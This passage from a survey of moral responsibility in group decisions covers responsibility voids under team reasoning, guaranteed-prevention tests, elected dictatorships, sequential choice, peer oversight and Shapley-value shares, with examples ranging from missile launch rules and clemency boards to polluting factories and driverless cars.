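In the farm committee, an expert who wants the policy adopted can't tell whether answering yes on surplus will help, because that depends on her colleagues' answers. If they could talk beforehand, they might agree to give the same answer on surplus and need. Who is responsible may therefore depend on whether people reason as individuals or as members of a group. Duijf pursued this question in his own work, using the idea of team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach, Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden developed.

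Suppose two people must each choose "high" or "low" without talking. They do best if both choose high, less well if both choose low, and get nothing if they choose differently. Someone who asks "What should I do?" should choose high if she expects the other to choose high, and low if she expects the other to choose low, but this reasoning gives her no grounds for expecting either. Someone who reasons as a member of a team asks "What should we do?" She concludes that both should choose high, so she chooses high.

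Many philosophers explain joint action by the intentions of the individuals involved, while work on team reasoning studies how people form those intentions. In *Beyond team-directed reasoning*, Duijf (2017) connected the two approaches in a formal analysis and criticised the team-reasoning approach. One difficulty is that a team may have several equally good plans, in which case "do your part in the best plan" does not settle what each member should do. In 2018 Duijf proposed "participatory reasoning", in which a member first works out which joint plans are best for the group. She then chooses the action most likely to help carry out one of them, given what she expects the others to do.

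Duijf judges whether someone is to blame for an outcome by looking for a fault in the reasoning that led to their choice. They may have had bad aims, overlooked an option they should have considered, or held an unreasonable expectation. He calls a situation competitive if individual reasoning is appropriate, and cooperative if participatory reasoning is appropriate.

Duijf argues that competitive situations contain no voids. If the members were justified in reasoning as individuals, they did not form a group that could be responsible for the result, even if it was tragic. If they weren't justified, because they sat on a committee that was supposed to work together, the members who reasoned only for themselves are at fault.

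This argument depends on a narrower definition of a void, under which a void exists only if the group is responsible and no member is. The definition used so far doesn't require the group to be responsible, so the tragedy among justified individualists is a void under that definition. Duijf has shown only that the tragedy gives Pettit no reason to blame a group.

Cooperative situations can contain voids even on the narrower definition, under conditions that depend on what the members are uncertain about. They may be uncertain about the world. Duijf imagines two academics who must agree before they can give a colleague tenure. The colleague is an excellent researcher, but only one of them believes this, so they reach no decision and he doesn't get tenure. The academic who misjudged him is to blame if she was careless. If her mistaken belief was justified, for example because she had studied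 his work carefully, there may be a void.

On this account, the hiring committee members who misjudged the candidate are to blame unless their judgement was justified, which is much the same result as Hindriks's. Duijf adds that experts' judgements are generally justified and laypeople's are not, so a committee of experts is more likely to produce a void. This is too simple, because a layperson may have relied on good advice, and we usually expect more care from an expert. Duijf does allow that the danger of voids may be a reason to demand better justification.

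Members may instead be uncertain about one another's choices. Duijf adapts an example from Sugden that has the same structure as Ines and Tom's missed meeting. A footballer must pass left or right while her teammate runs left or right, and they have no time to talk. She passes left, he runs right, and their team loses the match. Duijf concludes that this is a void, because neither guess was less reasonable than the other. It is also a void under weak dominance, because neither side is the better choice in every case.

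The two academics were wrong about a fact that one of them could have checked more carefully, whereas the footballers had no such fact to check because the right choice for each depended on the other's. With a prior agreement or a convention, each would have known which way to go. If players in their country always go right in such situations, the one who went left should have known to go right and is to blame. Duijf doubts that an agreement or a convention is available in every case, and without either, a void can remain even though both people were trying to cooperate.

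## The view that voids are the normal case

Under the definitions used so far, a void arises in a committee only under special conditions, such as a duty to vote honestly or a criterion that can count both for and against the same decision. Pavel Naumov, Jia Tao and their colleagues use a stricter test of individual responsibility, under which an ordinary majority vote is enough to produce a void.

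Under counterfactual responsibility, a person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Suppose three people vote at the same time on a motion and all vote yes. If any one of them had voted no, the other two votes would still have passed the motion, so none of them is responsible. Even if the motion passes by two to one, neither yes voter is responsible. Either could have defeated the motion by switching, but neither had an option that would have defeated it however the others voted.

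### Working backwards from the outcome

Naumov and Tao represent a decision as a tree that branches wherever one or more people make a choice. Every path ends in a yes or a no. To find out who could have prevented an outcome, they work back from the ends of the tree, a method called backward induction.

Let winₐ(o) be the set of points from which person a can guarantee outcome o. Two rules determine which points belong to it:

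- Every endpoint with outcome o belongs to winₐ(o).
- An earlier point belongs to winₐ(o) if a has an option there that leads to a point in winₐ(o) whatever the others choose.

Person a is responsible for the outcome at an endpoint if, at some point on the path to that endpoint, a could have guaranteed the opposite outcome.

Naumov and Tao apply this to the rule for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. Only the President can authorise a launch. Two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart, so neither officer can turn both.

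Once the President has authorised a launch, either officer can rule it out by not turning a key, but neither can guarantee it, because the other may refuse. One step earlier, the President can also rule out a launch by not authorising it, and the officers can already rule it out because they know they could refuse later. Nobody can guarantee a launch at any point.

| What happens | Outcome | Who is responsible |
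|---|---|---|
| The President does not authorise a launch | No launch | No one |
| The President authorises it, but at least one officer does not turn the key | No launch | No one |
| The President authorises it and both officers turn their keys | Launch | All three |

Suppose an enemy attacks the United States with nuclear weapons and the President decides not to retaliate. By this definition, the President isn't responsible for the lack of a response, because the officers might have ignored an order to launch. Stranger still, if one officer turns the key and the other refuses, the one who refused isn't responsible either, even though only that refusal stopped the launch. Braham and van Hees would hold that officer responsible if it was reasonable to expect them to turn the key.

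### Elected dictatorships

The missile rule produces voids because it gives three people the power to stop a launch and no one the power to ensure it. Naumov and Tao's 2025 theorem generalises this. They call someone a dictator at a point in a procedure if she can guarantee a yes from there and can also guarantee a no. A procedure is an "elected dictatorship" if every path through it includes a point at which someone is a dictator. Different paths may have different dictators, and they need not be chosen by election. They prove that when everyone always knows what has happened so far, a procedure has no voids if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

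An elected dictatorship has no voids because, whatever the outcome, someone on the path to it could have guaranteed the opposite. No other procedure avoids voids. To see why, consider a procedure without voids and follow any path to the first point at which somebody can guarantee an outcome. Suppose Ruth can guarantee a no there but not a yes. Nobody else can guarantee a yes either, since Ruth could block it. If Ruth follows her strategy for a no, it must be possible to reach a next point where she still can't guarantee a yes, or else she could have guaranteed one all along. Nobody else can guarantee a yes from that point either. Repeating this step leads to a no that nobody could have prevented, which is a void. But the procedure has no voids, so Ruth must have been able to guarantee a yes as well, which makes her a dictator.

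A simplified United States Senate fails the test. It has one Republican and one Democrat, who vote by paper ballot, and the Vice President breaks ties. If the senators disagree, the Vice President can settle the matter either way and is responsible for the result. If they agree, no one is responsible, because a senator who had voted the other way would only have handed the decision to the Vice President.

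A dean who can decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three is a dictator from the start. If she passes it on and the committee votes by majority, she alone is responsible for whatever it decides. Naumov and Tao remark that administrators often delegate unpopular decisions. It seems right that the dean can't escape responsibility by delegating, but much less right that three people who vote for a plainly unjust decision bear none.

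The theorem is also less sweeping than it looks, because it requires someone to be responsible whether the group decides yes or no. Often only one of these decisions is harmful. The two factories with 10 kg of pollutant each share responsibility if the fish die, although neither is a dictator, since neither can kill the fish alone. The missile rule also leaves no void after a harmful decision if a launch is the only harm in question. The dictator requirement has more force when both answers can do harm, as when a hiring committee may invite a bad candidate or turn away a good one.

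The theorem holds only for decisions with two outcomes, whereas Braham and van Hees's 2018 theorem needs at least three. Naumov and Tao give a procedure with three outcomes that has no voids and no dictator. In a simple case of this kind, one person strikes a name from a shortlist of three candidates, and a second person then chooses between the remaining two. The second person can keep out any particular candidate, so she is responsible for whoever gets the job. But she can't guarantee the job to any particular candidate, because the first person may have struck that name.

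### When people do not know everything

Two candidates for a seat on Northumberland County Council in England drew straws after a tied vote in 2017. Suppose Alice holds a long and a short straw so that Bob can't see which is which, and Bob draws one and loses. The other straw would have won him the seat, so by the definition above he had a winning strategy. But he can hardly be blamed for not drawing that straw when he didn't know which one it was.

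Naumov and Tao therefore add that the person must have known which strategy would work. A strategy counts only if it works at every point that she cannot tell apart from the actual one. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) summarises an earlier definition with a similar condition for groups, which must have had the power to avoid the outcome and known that they had it. With Naumov and Tao's addition, drawing straws leaves a void whatever the result, because Bob doesn't know which straw will win and Alice doesn't know which one he will draw.

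Having no voids is then no longer equivalent to being an elected dictatorship. If every path includes a point at which someone knows how to guarantee a yes and how to guarantee a no, there are no voids. But some procedures without voids don't meet this condition. Every procedure without voids does meet a weaker one, that someone knows how to guarantee one outcome and has a strategy for the other, perhaps without knowing what it is. But the weaker condition isn't enough to exclude voids. Suppose Bob may also give up the seat without drawing. He then knows how to lose, and one of the straws would make him win, so the weaker condition holds. If he draws and loses, still no one is responsible for his defeat.

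### Avoiding shared responsibility

A procedure may avoid voids by making several people responsible at once, but Naumov and Tao worry that those people will then blame one another. In their companion paper of June 2025, they ask which procedures never make more than one person responsible for an outcome. They consider only procedures in which people act one at a time and see every earlier move. Any such procedure that avoids shared responsibility is an elected dictatorship. With only two people, one is a dictator from the start.

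Under British rule, a bill in Maryland, Rhode Island or Connecticut needed the consent of the colony's assembly and then of the king. If it became law, both were responsible, because either could have stopped it. If the assembly rejected it, there was a responsibility void. Neither was responsible, because neither could have guaranteed that the bill would pass.

Responsibility can be shared even when there is a dictator. Under the American Constitution, Congress is a dictator if we treat it as a single agent, because it can reject a bill, or pass it and then override any veto. Yet it shares responsibility with the President when it fails to override a veto, as in the "circle of blame" example. The Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, avoided this by letting Congress legislate alone.

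A procedure can also avoid shared responsibility when no one is a dictator at the start. In Naumov and Tao's hypothetical example, an assembly can send a bill to the king or to the governor. The governor either returns it to the assembly or passes it on to the king, and whoever receives it last decides alone.

They note that a majority vote by paper ballot also avoids shared responsibility without needing a dictator, though their theorem doesn't cover simultaneous votes. With three or more voters, the ballot avoids shared responsibility only because nobody is ever responsible.

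### Choosing in turn

Voids are common when people choose at the same time, so an obvious remedy is to have them choose in turn. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) describe a salsa team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. Each brings a red, a white and a blue costume. The team will be disqualified unless Ann and at least one of the men wear the same colour at the opening ceremony. They forget to coordinate, and each wears a different colour.

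| Order of choosing | Who is responsible for the disqualification |
|---|---|
| All at once | No one |
| Ann, then Bob, then Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, then Charles, then Ann | Ann |

If Ann chooses first, either man can match her. If she chooses last, only she can be sure of a match, so there is neither a void nor shared responsibility. Jiang and Naumov point out that traffic rules such as give-way signs work similarly, because they determine which driver must respond to the other.

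Choosing in turn doesn't always prevent a responsibility void. In many American states, a prisoner on death row can receive clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose neither does, and the state executes an innocent person. If the board and the governor decided at the same time, neither could have guaranteed clemency. If the board decided first and refused, the governor could no longer grant clemency, and the board could not have been sure that the governor would agree. The same problem arises, with the roles reversed, if the governor decides first.

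Jiang and Naumov count only harmful outcomes in this work, so a peaceful result that no one could have guaranteed isn't a void. They write that many non-trivial procedures have neither voids nor shared responsibility, and that the earlier theorems suggest otherwise only because of the particular procedures they cover. This significantly qualifies the idea that voids are normal.

### Responsibility for the void itself

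If no one is responsible for a harm, someone may still be responsible for the fact that no one is. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned no one, the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer.

Shi (2023) developed the idea in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* from a real clemency case. In 1984 a Montana court sentenced Barry Beach to 100 years in prison for murder. Thirty years later the governor favoured clemency, but the board had made clear that it would refuse. State legislators then introduced a bill to let the governor decide alone.

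Shi adds another kind of responsibility, which she calls "seeing to it". A person sees to an outcome if she could guarantee it from the start, kept that ability throughout, and took the step that made it unavoidable. If only the board and the governor are involved, the board meets these conditions when it refuses. Shi proves that when two people act in turn and can see all earlier moves, the two kinds of responsibility together leave no voids.

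With three people, voids can return. If the legislature rejects the bill and the board then refuses clemency, no one is responsible for keeping Beach in prison. The board could no longer guarantee this outcome from the start, since the legislature could have taken the decision away from it. This verdict is hard to accept, because the board does exactly what it did before, and a power that the legislature declined to use hardly excuses the board.

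Shi holds both the legislature and the board responsible for the void. If the legislature had approved the bill, or the board had recommended clemency, the governor would have been responsible for whatever he decided. In fact, the Montana House approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor freed Beach that November.

There may be no one responsible for the void either, in which case one can ask who is responsible for that. Shi proves that repeating the question always leads to someone, unless the outcome was inevitable. It takes fewer steps than the tree has endpoints. Jiang and Naumov prove a much tighter bound for procedures in which n people act once each, in turn. In these procedures, someone is responsible by the nth order at the latest.

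In one example, three factories, A, B and C, each have 20 kg of pollutant and decide in that order whether to dump it.

| What happens | Who is responsible for the fish's death |
|---|---|
| Only C dumps | C, directly |
| A holds back and B dumps | B, at the second order |
| A dumps | A, at the third order |

If B had held back, C would have been directly responsible for any deaths, so B could have prevented the void. A couldn't have prevented it, because B might have dumped anyway. But by holding back, A could have ensured that someone was responsible at the first or second order.

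This method has the advantage of picking out individuals. If A holds back and both B and C dump, then under a theory of group responsibility B and C are to blame together, as the smallest group that could have saved the fish. Higher-order responsibility picks out only B. But it describes the fault oddly. When A dumps, A releases more than enough pollutant to kill the fish, yet is responsible only for a failure of accountability two steps removed from their death. The conference chair fits the theory better, because assigning responsibility was the chair's job.

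### How hard it is to find a void

The examples so far are small enough to check by hand, but real procedures can involve many more combinations of choices. If 30 people each make one yes-or-no choice, there are more than a billion combinations. Shi showed that a computer can check a procedure in time proportional to the size of its tree, but this helps little when the tree is that large.

A logical formula can often describe the same procedure much more briefly. Jiang and Naumov therefore ask how hard it is to check a procedure described this way for voids, when each person acts once and in a fixed order. A procedure has no voids exactly when, for every harmful combination of choices, there is a person with an option that avoids the harm for all choices the later people could make. This alternation of "for every", "there is" and "for all" places the problem in a class that computer scientists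 call Π₃. Jiang and Naumov prove that the problem is Π₃-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class.

Checking that responsibility is never shared is Π₂-complete, which has one fewer alternation. Surprisingly, checking for both properties at once is also only Π₂-complete, which makes it easier in this sense than checking for voids alone. No efficient method is known for any of the three problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Checking gets harder with higher-order responsibility, because checking whether someone is always responsible by order d is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so each further order adds two alternations.

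### Three factories and peer oversight

In *Responsible Mechanism Design* (2026), Naumov proposes a field devoted to designing procedures that make individuals accountable for collective decisions. Sarah Mohsen and Naumov take up this task in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (August 2026). They keep the choices and their consequences fixed but change who controls them.

Their first example is the earlier one with three factories and three lakes. Factory 1 must dump its pollutant in Lake A or B, Factory 2 in B or C, and Factory 3 in A or C. If two factories use the same lake, its fish die, which counts as harm. Six of the eight possible combinations are harmful, and all six are voids if the factories choose at the same time.

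The next table shows what happens if they choose in turn.

| Factory 1 | Factory 2 | Can Factory 3 still avoid harm? | Responsible if fish die |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Yes, by using C | Factory 3 |
| A | C | No | No one |
| B | B | No | No one |
| B | C | Yes, by using A | Factory 3 |

Harm is certain in the two middle rows whichever lake Factory 3 uses, so four of the six harmful combinations are still voids. Putting one company in charge of Factories 1 and 2 doesn't help, because it could use Lakes A and B, but Factory 3 might then use A as well. Merging Factories 1 and 3 doesn't help either, because Factory 2 moves between them and could still make harm certain. But a company that controls Factories 2 and 3 can always use the two lakes that Factory 1 left alone, so it is responsible for all six harmful combinations and no voids remain.

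This solution concentrates power. The company can guarantee either that all the fish survive or that some die, so it is a dictator in Naumov and Tao's sense. Mohsen and Naumov look for arrangements that provide more protection. A procedure has "peer k-oversight" if at least k people are responsible for every harmful outcome.

In their larger example, six factories choose in turn, and four loads of pollutant kill the fish in a lake. One manager controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. If either manager puts one load in each lake, the other can add at most two to any lake, so no lake gets more than three. Either manager could therefore have prevented any harm that occurs, and both are responsible for it. Neither can guarantee harm, because the other can always prevent it.

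Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of control makes at least k people responsible for every harm, then a division among just k people can do the same. They prove this by giving each point in the process a rank. A point has rank 0 if harm is certain from there. The rank of any other point is roughly the smallest number of avoidable mistakes that could lead from there to harm. No move lowers the rank by more than one, and wherever someone has a choice, at least one option doesn't lower it.

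If the process starts at rank k or higher, we can number the people from 1 to k and have person j make every choice at rank j. Harm can occur only if the rank falls to 0, so for each person j, the rank must at some point fall from j to j − 1. Person j made that move and could have avoided it, so each of the k people is responsible. If the process starts below rank k, no division of control can make k people responsible for every harm. The three factories start at rank 1, because one bad choice by Factory 2 can make harm certain, so no arrangement can make two people responsible for every harm.

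The same method gives an algorithm that finds a suitable division, or shows that none exists, in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows at most in proportion to a fixed power of the size of the procedure's diagram. This doesn't conflict with Jiang and Naumov's results, because the diagram can be vastly larger than a formula for the same procedure.

The division may be awkward in practice because it depends on rank, so different people may control the same factory depending on what the earlier factories did. Peer oversight also deliberately creates the shared responsibility that Naumov and Tao tried to avoid. Mohsen and Naumov value shared responsibility as a safeguard, since if one person makes a mistake, the other can still prevent the harm. At least when the harm is serious, that seems a better reason to share control than the fear of mutual blame is to concentrate it.

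### Is a guarantee too much to ask?

The main objection to counterfactual responsibility is that it excuses people who plainly helped to cause a harm. Mohsen and Naumov themselves describe three people who vote by paper ballot on whether to spare a cat's life. All three vote to kill it. No single voter could have guaranteed its survival, so none is responsible under this definition, although most people would say that all three are. A larger majority doesn't change the result. If 90 members of a committee of 100 vote for something cruel, none of the 90 is responsible under the definition.

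Mohsen and Naumov consider an alternative, "bimodal" responsibility, which also holds a person responsible if her action made the harm unavoidable. Unlike Shi, they don't require her to have been able to guarantee the harm from the start. In the three-factory example, this removes all four voids, because in each of them Factory 2 made the death of the fish certain and is therefore responsible. More generally, this definition leaves no voids in procedures where people act one at a time, chance plays no part and the harm isn't inevitable from the start, because if the harm occurs, someone must have taken the step that made it inevitable.

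But the alternative still excuses all three people who voted to kill the cat, since no single ballot made its death certain. If they had voted aloud, one after another, the second vote would have made it certain, and only the second voter would be responsible. The other two voted the same way and wanted the same result, so speaking order seems a poor reason to excuse them.

One way to hold all three responsible is to ask whether each did her best to avoid the harm, as Duijf and Van De Putte do with weak dominance. Mohsen and Naumov agree that this test captures the common view of the cat's death, but say it is unclear what a best effort would be when people act in turn. Naumov and Tao conclude that anyone who wants a procedure with neither voids nor dictators will have to consider other forms of responsibility.

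Counterfactual responsibility can also be too harsh. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry behind him ran into his car and broke his neck. In Jiang and Naumov's model of the accident, the lorry was too heavy to stop in time whatever its driver did, while the uncle could have avoided the collision by driving on. The uncle is therefore responsible under the definition, but the lorry driver is not. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone could reasonably have expected the uncle to drive on, or whether the lorry driver should have kept a greater distance.

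## Why the results disagree

The results about voids disagree mainly because theorists differ about what it takes to be able to avoid an outcome that also depends on other people. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov start from the principle, discussed by Frankfurt, that nobody is morally responsible for an action unless they could have acted differently. The other theorists build on some version of the same idea.

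Braham and van Hees require only that a group member had an acceptable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the harm. Duijf and Van De Putte ask whether another option weakly dominated the one she chose, meaning that it would have avoided the harm in every case where her choice would have and in at least one more. Naumov and his colleagues require that she had an option that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did.

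Avoidance potential and weak dominance both compare what a person did with what else she could have done. Guaranteed prevention instead applies a fixed standard, which an option meets only if it prevents the harm in every case.

### Four cases and three tests

The table applies each test to four cases. The hiring committee invites a candidate every member thinks is unfit. Three people unanimously vote for a harmful motion. Ines and Tom each go where the other seems more likely to be, and miss each other. Three factories on three lakes dump their pollutant at the same time, and two of them choose the same lake.

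| Case | Higher avoidance potential | Weak dominance | Guaranteed prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring committee | All three responsible | All three responsible | Void |
| Unanimous vote | All three responsible | All three responsible | Void |
| Ines and Tom | Void | Void* | Void |
| Three factories | Void | Void* | Void |

The table is this reference's own calculation. It assumes that every option is acceptable, including an insincere vote. The voters and the factories know nothing about one another's plans, so for avoidance potential they treat all combinations of the others' choices as equally likely. Ines and Tom have the same crossed beliefs as before, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

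The asterisks mark verdicts that go beyond the published definition. Duijf and Van De Putte define weak dominance only for groups of at least three people who vote on a common list of criteria. A vote on one motion fits this definition because it can be treated as a list with a single criterion, but the cases of the friends and the factories don't fit. Braham and van Hees's 2018 definitions assume at least three possible outcomes. The vote on the motion has fewer, but only their theorem depends on that assumption.

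In both votes, a member could have made a safer choice by voting no throughout. That strategy has an avoidance potential of 1 and weakly dominates what she did, but it does not guarantee that the harm is avoided, because the other two members can outvote her.

The factories' case is Ines and Tom's problem with three participants. Factory 1 stands between Lakes A and B, Factory 2 between B and C, and Factory 3 between C and A, so the lakes and factories form a ring. The fish all survive only if every factory sends its pollutant the same way round. If they don't, each factory contributes to the harm, since any two that send their pollutants opposite ways are enough to cause it. A factory that chooses clockwise avoids contributing only if both of the others also choose clockwise, which has a probability of 1/4, and the same is true of anticlockwise. So neither direction is better in every case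 or guarantees that the factory avoids contributing.

That verdict depends on the factories' ignorance. Suppose Factory 1 thought each of the others was independently 60 per cent likely to go clockwise. Going clockwise would then have an avoidance potential of 0.36, compared with 0.16 for going anticlockwise, so Factory 1 would be responsible if it went anticlockwise and fish died.

The tests disagree about the two votes because voting no is better than voting yes but isn't enough to stop the motion. They agree about the coordination failures because no option was better. When people choose at the same time, an option that guarantees prevention weakly dominates any option that led to the harm, and its avoidance potential is 1. So a person who is responsible under guaranteed prevention is also responsible under the other two tests, as long as the option that guaranteed prevention was acceptable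 and she saw some chance that her actual choice would lead to harm. The reverse doesn't hold, which is why Naumov and his colleagues find so many more voids.

Avoidance potential and weak dominance give the same results in the four cases but different results for the farm policy committee. The committee's unanimous rejection of the policy is a void under weak dominance, but it is not a void under avoidance potential if the odds are equal.

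Pettit disagrees with Braham and van Hees about whether an insincere vote is an acceptable option, and choosing between the tests would not settle this.

### What each test gets right, and its worst verdict

Avoidance potential depends on what people believed when they acted, and under this test someone can be responsible for a harm that would have happened anyway. Its worst results come from very small differences in avoidance potential. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 50.1 per cent chance that Tom will be at the station, but goes to the café because it is closer. The avoidance potential is 0.501 for the station and 0.499 for the café, so she is responsible for the missed meeting. At exactly 50 per cent, she would not have been. Even if the test leaves open how much responsibility she bears, it seems odd that a tenth of a percentage point should determine whether she bears any.

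Weak dominance avoids this problem because it doesn't use probabilities, which people in a committee often can't estimate. But under this test, someone can ignore what she knows and still not count as responsible. Suppose Ines is 99 per cent sure that Tom will be at the station and still goes to the café. The station does not weakly dominate the café, because Tom might have gone to the café, so she is not responsible. Duijf and Van De Putte assume that people have no idea how likely the others' choices are, and they leave relaxing that assumption to future work. Their test is therefore not meant for Ines's case, but it also suits few real groups, because members usually know something about one another.

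Under guaranteed prevention, no one is responsible for a harm she lacked the power to stop, which is the definition's strength. An investigator who knows the rules and the moves can often apply it without asking what anyone believed. Its least acceptable result is that when a group votes unanimously for something cruel, no voter is responsible. It can also be too harsh, as in the case of the driver who braked at a yellow light. The principle Frankfurt discussed makes the ability to do otherwise necessary for responsibility, but not sufficient. Under counterfactual responsibility it is the only requirement, so nothing excuses a person who had the power to prevent a harm but no good reason to use it.

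### Choosing between the tests

Overdetermination counts most clearly against guaranteed prevention. In their 2009 draft, Braham and van Hees warn against confusing avoidance potential with control over outcomes, an idea central to Peter van Inwagen's "Principle of Possible Prevention". In the case of the two snipers who fire at the same victim, each is responsible for the death under avoidance potential, but neither is under guaranteed prevention, because neither could have saved the victim. A defender of guaranteed prevention could still fault each sniper for firing, but would have to accept that nobody is responsible for the death. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a strong reason to reject guaranteed prevention as a full account of responsibility.

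All three tests excuse people who did their best, so fairness to those people is less help in choosing between the tests. Some option always has the highest avoidance potential. Duijf and Van De Putte show that every member has at least one ballot that no other ballot weakly dominates. And if someone uses an option that guarantees prevention, the harm does not occur. The tests differ over people who did not do their best. Suppose the harmful motion passes by two votes to one. Under avoidance potential and weak dominance, the two supporters are responsible and the dissenter is not. Under guaranteed prevention, all three have the same excuse, although only the dissenter tried to stop the motion.

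"Doing your best" here means only doing your best to avoid one particular outcome. Voting no three times is the safest choice for a member who fears a bad appointment, but the worst for one who fears turning away a good candidate. Duijf and Van De Putte acknowledge that a member may have to vote untruthfully to escape responsibility, since their test gives no special weight to personal convictions. They point out that Braham and van Hees's approach can give convictions that weight by treating an honest ballot as the only acceptable one. This option is an advantage when the members are judges or experts.

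The tests also differ in how well they guide conduct. Avoidance potential gives people a reason to choose the option least likely to contribute to harm, even when they can't prevent it. But nobody on a committee works out such probabilities. Braham and van Hees reply in the draft that people rely on "moral heuristics", simple rules that usually lead to the same conclusion as the full analysis. They give as a rough example Peter Singer's principle that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.

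Weak dominance can be laborious too. With three members and three criteria, checking a single ballot may take 448 comparisons (seven other ballots, each against 64 combinations of the colleagues' votes), although Duijf and Van De Putte's theorems make most of this unnecessary. Weak dominance is also no help in choosing between two options when neither dominates the other, even to someone who has a good idea of what the others will do. Guaranteed prevention is no help to anyone who can't guarantee that the harm is prevented, which includes every member of an ordinary committee. A member who cared only about escaping responsibility under that test would have no reason to vote no.

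Guaranteed prevention, however, has an advantage for the designer of a procedure. She can't know what future members will believe about one another, but she can know what powers the rules give them. If the rules ensure that someone could always have prevented the harm, nobody can later claim that no one could have. It therefore seems best to judge people after the event by avoidance potential, with some allowance for trivial differences, and to compare procedures beforehand by guaranteed prevention. On that view, Naumov and his colleagues have shown that individual control over outcomes is rare in groups, but not that individual responsibility is rare.

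### Dividing responsibility into shares

All three tests give a yes-or-no answer for each person. Another approach treats responsibility as a quantity and divides it among the people involved, usually using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group produces among its members.

Take the unanimous vote, and imagine that the three yes votes arrive one at a time in a random order. One yes is not enough to pass the motion and two are, so the second voter always makes the difference. Each voter comes second in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/3. In general, person i's share is

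Σ [ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J) ].

The sum covers every group J that does not include i, and n is the number of people. The value v(J) measures how far J's conduct secures the outcome. Here it is 1 if J's votes are enough to pass the motion and 0 if they aren't. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of J come before i in a random order.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends this method to outcomes that depend partly on chance. Here v(J) is the probability of the harm if the members of J act as they actually did and everyone else does whatever makes the harm least likely. In the paper's example, two driverless cars approach a junction in snow and crash because neither brakes. If car 1 had braked, it would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and car 2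 would have had a 0.6 chance if it had braked.

| Cars that don't brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| Car 1 only | 0.6 |
| Car 2 only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

By not braking, car 1 adds 0.48 to the probability of a crash if car 2 brakes and 0.8 if car 2 doesn't. The average, 0.64, is its share. Car 2 adds 0.08 or 0.4, so its share is 0.24. Car 1 has the larger share because it was more likely to have been able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88. Mu and Najib assign neither car the remaining 0.12, which is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked.

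Measures of influence that look at one individual at a time can fail when an outcome is overdetermined. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) studies robots and pedestrians that get in one another's way on a grid. Each can stay put or move up to four steps in any of four directions, which makes 17 possible moves. An existing measure of one party's influence on a person counts how many more moves she would have had if that party had stayed still. In one scene, a robot and a pedestrian block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. If only one of them had stayed still, the other would still have blocked both moves, so each has a measured influence of zero.

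George and colleagues therefore ask what would have happened if a whole group had stayed still. By this measure, the robot and the first pedestrian together took away two moves. An algorithm then ranks individuals in tiers, placing those who restrict someone on their own, or only in combination with others, above those whose influence depends on what people in a higher tier did. In the same scene, one pedestrian restricts the robot's moves alone, and two others do so only as a pair, which the individual measure misses. The method repairs the causal part of an inquiry much as the NESS test does, but does not settle whether anyone had an acceptable alternative.

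### Do shares remove voids?

Mu and Najib's shares of responsibility always add up to the difference between the probability of the harm given what people did and the lowest probability they could have achieved together, a property they call "efficiency". If people made a harm more likely than it had to be, the total is above zero, so at least one person has a positive share. Voids are therefore impossible, but only because of how the shares are defined.

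Applying the method to the coordination failures shows what this costs. Ines and Tom get half each, although each made the best choice they could. With the factories, suppose that Factories 1 and 2 both use Lake B while Factory 3 uses Lake C. Factory 1 went clockwise and the other two anticlockwise. Factory 1's share is 2/3, because the harm was certain once it and either of the others had acted, whereas Factories 2 and 3 left Factory 1 a way to save the fish. Those two get 1/6 each. Factories 1 and 2 poisoned the same lake, yet one share is four times the other, and Factory 2 has no larger a share than Factory 3, which had Lake C to itself. No factory could have known that it would be the odd one out. (These shares, too, are this reference's own calculation.)

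The method assigns these shares because it compares what happened with what the whole group could have achieved by acting together. Ines and Tom could have met if they had coordinated, but their difficulty was that they had no way to do so. Heitzig and Hiller's requirement that some group be responsible for any avoidable harm has the same limitation. Both approaches consider what everyone could have done together instead of what each person could have done.

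It is also unclear whether moral responsibility can be divided. Braham and van Hees mention in their draft that the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued against treating it as shares of a fixed sum. The Shapley value assigns half of the death to each of the two snipers and one hundredth of the decision to each member of a unanimous committee of 100. But a murderer does not become half as responsible because someone else fired too. Equal shares make more sense for a bill, where the total is fixed and each person's payment reduces what the others owe.

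Mu and Najib don't claim to have formalised moral responsibility, but they hope their approach can help to do so. One could first use one of the three tests to decide who is responsible, then use their approach to divide the responsibility among those people only. In the unanimous vote, all three voters would be responsible by the avoidance potential test, and each would again get a third. In the case of Ines and Tom, no one is responsible by any of the tests, so no one would receive a share.

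## Whether a void is a blameless harm

A harm is blameless if no one deserves blame for the outcome or for any earlier conduct that led to it. Many voids are not blameless, because someone did wrong even though no one is responsible for the outcome. Under guaranteed prevention, the two factories that each dump 20 kg of pollutant into the river are not responsible for the death of the fish. But the managers of each factory chose to release a lethal load, and they deserve blame for that whatever the other factory did.

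A harm can also be blameless without being a void. Under the same test, the driver who braked at a yellow light is responsible for the collision that followed, but hardly anyone would blame him. Blameless harms and voids overlap more under Braham and van Hees's test, because many ordinary excuses amount to saying that a person had no reasonable alternative.

### Risks, attitudes and careless judgements

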